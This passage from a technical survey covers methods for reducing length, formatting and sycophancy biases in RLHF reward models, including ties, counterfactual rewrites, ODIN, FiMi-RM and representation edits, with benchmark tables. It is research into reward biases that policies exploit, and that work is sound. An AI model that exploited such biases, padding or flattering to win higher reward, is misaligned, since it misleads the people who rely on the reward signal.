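A tie changes nothing when its margin m is zero, so some ties are more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives how much each tie should reduce reliance on shortcuts. The method first trains a model on the ordinary pairs and then estimates the effect of adding one tie with a small weight. The estimate is the product of tanh(m/2), which measures how strongly the tie affects the model, and an alignment factor, which measures whether that effect reduces the model's overall reliance on shortcuts after the other coefficients adjust. Some ties increase that reliance.

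Computing the alignment factor requires gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The margin is much cheaper, because it requires only scoring the two answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues proved that if the shortcut differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2)

A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. The best rule that uses only margins is to take the ties with the largest margins, regardless of which answer the model scores higher.

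In simulations with a linear model, the predicted effect of a single tie had the right sign 99.8% of the time. Choosing 100 ties by margin worked as well as choosing about 300 at random. For a small neural reward model, 500 ties chosen by margin beat 1,500 random ones.

They then tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the safe answer always won and usually contained more copies of an emoji. The ties paired the safe answer with a copy of itself without emojis. The table gives accuracy after reversing the shortcut.

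| Task | 500 random ties (%) | 500 ties chosen by margin (%) | Ties chosen by margin needed to beat 750 random ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 | 300 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 | 500 |

Selection by margin did about as well as the more compute-intensive estimate on hotels and better on emojis. Its advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the size of the pool.

These ties were reliable because the researchers controlled the irrelevant details. Selecting by margin could be risky with ordinary answers, because a rewrite might accidentally remove an important fact. A good reward model would then correctly give the pair a large margin, so the selection rule would favour this false tie, and training on it would weaken the model's preference for accuracy.

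### Moving answers to other prompts

One way to create ties without rewriting anything is to move answers to prompts they do not address. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combined each prompt and its two answers with four answers from two other prompts. This produces 14 new pairs:

- eight pairs with one answer to the prompt and one off-topic answer, in which the on-topic answer wins;
- six pairs with two off-topic answers, labelled as ties.

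For example, if chosen answers in the original data often use bold text, bold text now appears in winners, losers and ties. The method requires no list of shortcuts and no calls to a language model. Its main drawback is that the reward model must train on many more pairs. It also assumes that the rejected answer to a prompt is still better than an answer to a different question.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues applied the method to a model based on Gemma 2 9B that reads both answers together and predicts the winner. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A DPO policy trained with the new model's judgements had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary model's judgements.

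They also argue that training on these pairs stops prompt-independent features from causally affecting the predicted preference. However, a flexible model could learn to ignore formatting when both answers are off-topic but still reward it when both are relevant. The method also treats all prompt-independent features as artefacts, including clarity and harmlessness. It is less suited to correcting sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt.

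*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines off-topic ties with rewrites that change quality. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and the better version is labeled as preferred in the new pair. Developers do not have to name any shortcuts, but the list of good attributes must be right.

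Improving an answer can also change its length or style, so Crome places both versions under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The training data then includes these changes without a difference in relevant quality. Finally, Crome keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain. Like selection by margin, this filter may favour failed rewrites, because an ordinary reward model's prediction will also differ from a wrong label. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning.

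### Rewriting answers to oppose a known bias

If developers know the bias, they can create pairs that contradict it. For each of the five features in their study, Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected, then fine-tuned the reward models on them. The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and performance on RewardBench held up.

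The labels for rewritten pairs need as much care as the rewrites. Labelling the exaggerated version as the worse response is reasonable for vagueness, but people in the study liked lists. Penalising lists, or even labelling those pairs as ties, would move a model away from human preferences.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers, which gave them about 474,000 pairs where the rewrite changed an answer's length but not its meaning, and another 471,000 where it changed the content but kept the length.

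They then checked whether changing only the length reversed a reference reward model's choice. They counted a pair as biased if the choice reversed in more than half of its comparisons, and 47% of pairs met this criterion. For these pairs, they kept the comparisons in which the choice reversed and used the reversed choice as the new label. They also added pairs in which an original answer beat an equally long version with worse content. The final dataset had 412,286 pairs.

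The new labels for the length rewrites come from the reference model and can contradict the original annotators' labels. This is reasonable only if the reference model evaluates content well once length no longer biases it.

The table compares the starting reward model, the fine-tuned one, and ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length. The third column covers pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B of a policy trained with each reward model.

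| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Accuracy when the shorter answer won (%) | Policy's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.6 | 24.9 | 19.0 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| Fine-tuned on rewrites | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.2 |

The new pairs clearly removed most of the length bias, and the policy's answers were 45% shorter on average. But random guessing would score 50% on both accuracy tests, and the fine-tuned model was within three points of that in all four RewardBench categories, so these tests provide little evidence that it can judge quality. The policy's higher win rate suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned something useful, but the experiment should be repeated with a stronger base model than the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA.

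### Finding the biases first

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a language model to find biases, then corrects them. Given two answers and a reward model's preference, this explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the higher score. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

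For one reward model, the best version's explanations passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's.

The method used 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B to find six possible biases, including padding, formal wording and repetition of details from the prompt. Nobody had to name the biases beforehand, but a language model still had to decide which rewarded behaviours were unrelated to quality. This can be difficult to judge. For example, one of the six is "quantified uncertainty", which can be useful when the numbers have a basis.

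To correct the biases, He and colleagues had GPT-4o insert them into rejected answers from the Skywork preference data, leaving the chosen answers unchanged. In the resulting pairs, the shortcut favours the rejected answer. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The next table gives average scores on two bias benchmarks.

| Reward model and benchmark | Before (%) | Ordinary pairs added (%) | Targeted pairs added (%) |
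|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

In the control, ordinary pairs alone produced 60–70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. Targeting the biases contributed more on JudgeBiasBench for the two older models. In RewardHackBench's style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any model, even though pairs with polished wording might seem most useful there. Scores on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, changed by less than two points in either direction.

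### When a rewrite changes quality

All the rewriting methods depend on changing one attribute of an answer without changing another. The effect of a mistake depends on the label. If a rewrite accidentally makes a rejected answer worse, as could happen in RewardExplainer, the label is still correct but the pair is less useful. If the rewrite makes that answer better, the label may become wrong. For a tie, any change in quality makes the label wrong.

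Ties seem to work even when the two answers differ slightly and randomly in quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues simulated ties whose quality differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the shortcut differences, and these ties still greatly reduced reliance on the shortcut. But the simulation drew the two differences independently, so the answer with more of the shortcut was no more likely to be the better one.

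Errors that always favour the same kind of answer are more harmful. Suppose lengthening an answer by one unit also adds 0.2 units of quality, perhaps because the rewriter includes an extra example. If the original and the longer answer are labelled a tie, the loss on that pair is lowest when a + 0.2b = 0. With enough of these ties, the model learns to penalise length to cancel the value of the extra example.

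Checks can catch some of these errors. To build their test pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model exaggerate the feature and then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compared the two rewrites. Because the model had written both versions, any side effects of the rewriting were more likely to cancel out. Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to check whether meaning had changed, but it rejected only about 1% or fewer of the generated pairs, so either GPT-4o-mini almost never made mistakes or the classifier missed them.

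A more direct test would be to show people a sample of the supposed ties without revealing which answer is the rewrite. If they usually prefer the longer version, the rewriter is probably adding quality, or the people share the length bias. DynaCF avoids the labelling problem by using rewrites only as probes.

### Large-scale curation

The formula for the length coefficient implies that more data won't help if the new pairs resemble the old ones, but more data could help if curation changes what the pairs contain. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million filtered pairs, more than 300 times the 80,000 used for the original Skywork models.

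Both generations include a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy fell from 42.4 points for the original model to 10.5 for the new one, and Normal accuracy rose. None of the reweighting or rewriting methods described so far has produced a comparable improvement on this benchmark. But the cause of the improvement is unclear, because the new data differ in size, sources and label quality as well as in their balance of shortcuts.

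Curation can also overcorrect, as it may have done in the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model, which gives padded maths answers lower scores. A small set of ties, each pairing a concise and a padded version of the same correct answer, might fix this without new human judgements of quality. The gain may be modest, since in RewardExplainer targeted pairs improved the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 model by only 0.3 to 0.4 points more than ordinary pairs did. That model may have had fewer biases left to correct, or the new pairs may have targeted the wrong ones.

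## Separating or correcting bias in the reward score

Some methods change the reward score rather than the training pairs or their weights. They either train the model to keep the bias in a separate part of its score or correct the scores of a model that is already trained. Such corrections need no retraining, so a developer can apply them to a reward model that someone else trained. Both approaches require deciding which part of the score is bias, which is hard for length because a longer answer is sometimes better.

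### Separate scores for quality and length

A reward model's last layer, or head, turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the model two linear heads, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the Bradley–Terry loss on the combined score r_Q + r_L;
- |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation within a batch;
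- |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads.

The second term moves the length signal into r_L, and the third makes the heads depend on different directions in the representation. After training, the developer discards the length head. The method needs only preference pairs and token counts.

On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, the correlation between r_Q and length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Despite the near-zero correlation, much of the preference for length remained within pairs, as in the earlier example with two length bins. Accuracy was 82.4% when the chosen answer was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for ordinary training. The longer answer won 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN preferred it in about 73% of pairs, down from 78%.

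Policies trained with ODIN still improved. Chen and colleagues used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and compared policies whose answers had the same average length. When that average was 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the ODIN policies higher than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

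### Fitting a curved relation

ODIN penalises only a linear relation. If rewards rise with length up to 200 words and then fall by the same amount, the correlation can be zero even though length still affects the score. FiMi-RM, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first learns the shape of the relation. Its procedure

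1. trains an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias;
2. trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, by maximising the correlation between its prediction r̂ and the reward r;
3. continues training the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, switching between the two models every eight steps so that r̂ keeps up with the remaining bias.

If the small network could represent any function of length, the penalty would reach zero only when the average reward was the same at every length. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

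The table shows accuracy on a set of dialogues in which the longer answer won 58% of pairs. The last column can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen answer longer (%) | Chosen answer shorter (%) | Longer answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 57 |
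| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 54 |

FiMi-RM scored the longer answer higher about as often as people preferred it, with little change in overall accuracy. In best-of-eight selection, it raised the length-controlled win rate against the starting policy from 68.3% with the ordinary reward model to 72.6% for Qwen, and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. ODIN reached 71.4% and 63.5%. DPO training on FiMi-RM's labels gave smaller gains of 3.6 and 2.1 points over ordinary labels, and the policies' answers were about 30% shorter.

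### Subtracting the average score at each length

A developer can also estimate the length bias after training and subtract it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(answer) = r*(answer) + b(length)

They estimate b by locally weighted regression, which predicts the score at each length from a line fitted mainly to answers of similar length. The corrected margin is

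m − [b̂(length of chosen answer) − b̂(length of rejected answer)]

Suppose scores average 1.0 for 100-word answers and 1.8 for 300-word answers. If a 300-word answer scores 0.5 above a 100-word one, subtracting the 0.8 difference in averages gives a corrected margin of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

The method needs scored answers but no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one CPU. Its main assumption is that answers of any two lengths have the same true reward on average. If longer answers really are better on average, the correction removes that difference along with the bias.

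Across 33 reward models, the regression with a length penalty raised the RewardBench score by an average of 3.11 points. A version that corrected for Markdown lists instead of length raised it by 1.86 points. Huang and colleagues also used length-corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with using uncorrected scores, this raised the policy's length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

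In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied the same regression to the reward model FsfairX. It overcorrected on RM-Bench, turning a bias towards richer style into a bias against it. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on Hard.

One likely reason is that the regression pools answers to different prompts. Fein and colleagues tested the regression on sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, using the five reward models from their audit. Pooled across prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within prompts it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In three of the five models, a preference for longer answers became a preference for shorter ones. Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation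 is the one within prompts.

### Removing a direction from the representation

The correction that Fein and colleagues propose, mechanistic reward shaping, changes the model's representation of an answer just before the reward head. To find the direction that represents length, they take concise and padded versions of correct answers to the same maths questions. The direction p is the average representation of the padded answers minus that of the concise ones, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with representation h, the method removes the part that lies along p:

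h_new = h − α(p · h)p

where α = 1 removes all of it. If the head is linear with weights w, this subtracts α(p · h)(w · p) from the score. The correction can work in either direction, since w · p is positive if the model rewards padding and negative if it penalises it.

Accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalised padding, and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Accuracy on concise answers changed by less than one point for both. The older DeBERTa model favoured padding, and its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on padded answers and from 49.5% to 45.8% on concise ones. The correction removed its preference for padding but could not teach it to judge maths, which it had never learned to do. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

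In best-of-64 selection on maths questions, average accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 62.8% with mechanistic reward shaping and 61.2% with the length regression. The gain from mechanistic reward shaping came entirely from DeBERTa, since the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

Whether the correction reduces bias depends on how bias is defined. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. This made the model more biased by the standard behind the regression, under which the average score should be the same at every length. Fein and colleagues require only that length not change the score when correctness stays the same, and the model did become less biased in that sense. Their definition is easier to defend, but it is hard to apply to open-ended requests. For those, they built the direction from the two longest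 and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, which does not hold quality constant.

Correcting a bias can also remove a useful signal that shares its direction, as happened with sycophancy. On the BigBench questions, the correction reduced how often a user's wrong suggestion misled Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

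### Suppressing formatting features and neurons

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used existing autoencoders to find and remove formatting features from reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and produce a plain-text copy of each with the same words. They then ranked the features by

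score = average difference between the versions / (variance of the difference + ε)

after rescaling both quantities to lie between 0 and 1. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. SteerRM sets the ten highest-ranked features to zero and reconstructs the activations from the rest. It needs the paired answers and an autoencoder that suits the model, but no human preferences.

On RM-Bench, accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points across six models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The Tulu 3 reward model gained the most, 10.3 points, rising from 33.9% to 44.2%. Average accuracy fell 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 29, so most of the bias remains. RM-Bench varies length as well as Markdown, so removing formatting features alone probably cannot close the gap. Patterning, with its main target, gained about twice as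 much on Hard but lost almost three times as much on Easy.

Sun and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is necessary, because subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations left most models near chance. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, which in a linear model would shift all scores equally and change no rankings. The damage must therefore come from how later layers process the shifted activations. Mechanistic reward shaping removes a different amount from each answer and does little harm even without an autoencoder.

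Developers also need to take care when reusing the features. Applying features found in Skywork's model to the Tulu 3 model raised Hard accuracy to 62.3% but lowered Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%. Sun and colleagues tested only how well the reward models ranked answers, so the effect on a trained policy is unknown.

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons instead. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then replace those activations with their median values, m*, for both answers:

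corrected margin = r(answer 1, m*) − r(answer 2, m*)

In causal terms, this is a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of an answer on its score when the selected neurons are held fixed. The features are simple counts, but choosing how many neurons to replace requires preference labels.

The effect on RM-Bench was small. For GRM, a two-billion-parameter model, replacing 1.7% of neurons raised accuracy on Hard from 45.7% to 47.6%. For FsfairX, replacing 0.085% of neurons lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0%. A successful correction should lower accuracy on Easy, but Shinoda and colleagues count its stability as an advantage over length corrections.

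They also used the corrected FsfairX scores to label data for DPO. The table gives the policies' results on AlpacaEval 2, where LC is the length-controlled win rate.

| Correction to FsfairX | Llama 3 8B, LC (%) | Llama 3 8B, win rate (%) | Gemma 2 9B, LC (%) | Gemma 2 9B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 61.0 | 54.6 |
| Local regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 51.3 |
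| Neuron intervention | 39.5 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 60.5 |

The two length corrections raised the length-controlled win rate the most but lowered the ordinary win rate, possibly in part because the judge favours longer answers. The neuron intervention improved both measures a little. This improvement probably didn't come from a weaker length bias, because the longer answer won 63.2% of the newly labelled pairs without the intervention and 63.4% with it.

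### When length is part of quality

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right influence of length depends on the request. They expect people to want detail after "Explain to me like I'm five", but a direct answer to "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" Their method, ALBM, starts with two heads like ODIN's but keeps the length score and multiplies it by a number g that depends on the prompt:

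reward = r_Q(prompt, answer) + g(prompt) × r_L(prompt, answer)

The model learns g from the same preference pairs, so ALBM needs no labels for the type of request.

On WebGPT, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary training, 57.9% with ODIN and 63.2% with ALBM. Bu and colleagues also report results for "length-sensitive" pairs, where the longer answer won, and "length-neutral" pairs, where the shorter one did. These are the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, and the labels do not indicate whether a request needs a long answer. ALBM failed on 30.5% of the aligned pairs and 46.6% of the conflicting ones, compared with 19.5% and 64.2% for ordinary training. ALBM therefore has a weaker overall preference for length, but these results do not show that it can recognise which requests need a long answer.

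A more relevant test used four categories of Reddit questions, including cooking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much each model's accuracy depended on which one was longer. Across the categories, ALBM's dependence on length matched the differences in people's ratings more closely than ODIN's did. But those ratings may have a length bias too.

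With PPO and GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy and 198 before training. ALBM's advantage in reward-model accuracy was less consistent. It was more accurate than ordinary training on a set of dialogues, but less accurate on a set of technical questions and with two other base models.

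The two example requests show how a score correction and a sample weight can go wrong. Suppose half the training pairs resemble the explanation request and half the garlic question, and the answers in each pair differ only in length. People choose the longer explanation 80% of the time because the detail helps. They choose the longer garlic answer 60% of the time out of habit, although the extra text adds nothing. The reward model should therefore give the longer explanation a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the longer garlic answer a margin of 0.

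| Method | Margin for longer explanation | Margin for longer garlic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 1.39 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Score correction, same for all prompts | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Balancing weights based on length alone | 0.54 | −0.44 |
| Balancing weights within each type of request | 0 | 0 |
| Either correction, for garlic questions only | 1.39 | 0 |

The score correction subtracts 0.90, the average advantage of longer answers, from both margins. The longer answer wins in 70% of all pairs, so balancing weights subtract log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Both methods remove most of the legitimate preference for a detailed explanation and penalise the longer garlic answer. Balancing each type of request separately fixes the garlic question but removes the whole preference for detailed explanations.

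ALBM can represent the correct margins by setting g to zero for garlic questions. But its Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at margins of 1.39 and 0.41, the same as in ordinary training, because it learns g from the same choices, and there is no way to tell from those choices that the 80% reflects a need and the 60% a habit. To find out, a developer could show people garlic answers with and without the extra text and ask whether the extra text was useful to them. The developer could then correct only the garlic questions, either by subtracting 0.41 from the longer answer's margin or by giving pairs won by the shorter answer 1.5 times the weight of the others.
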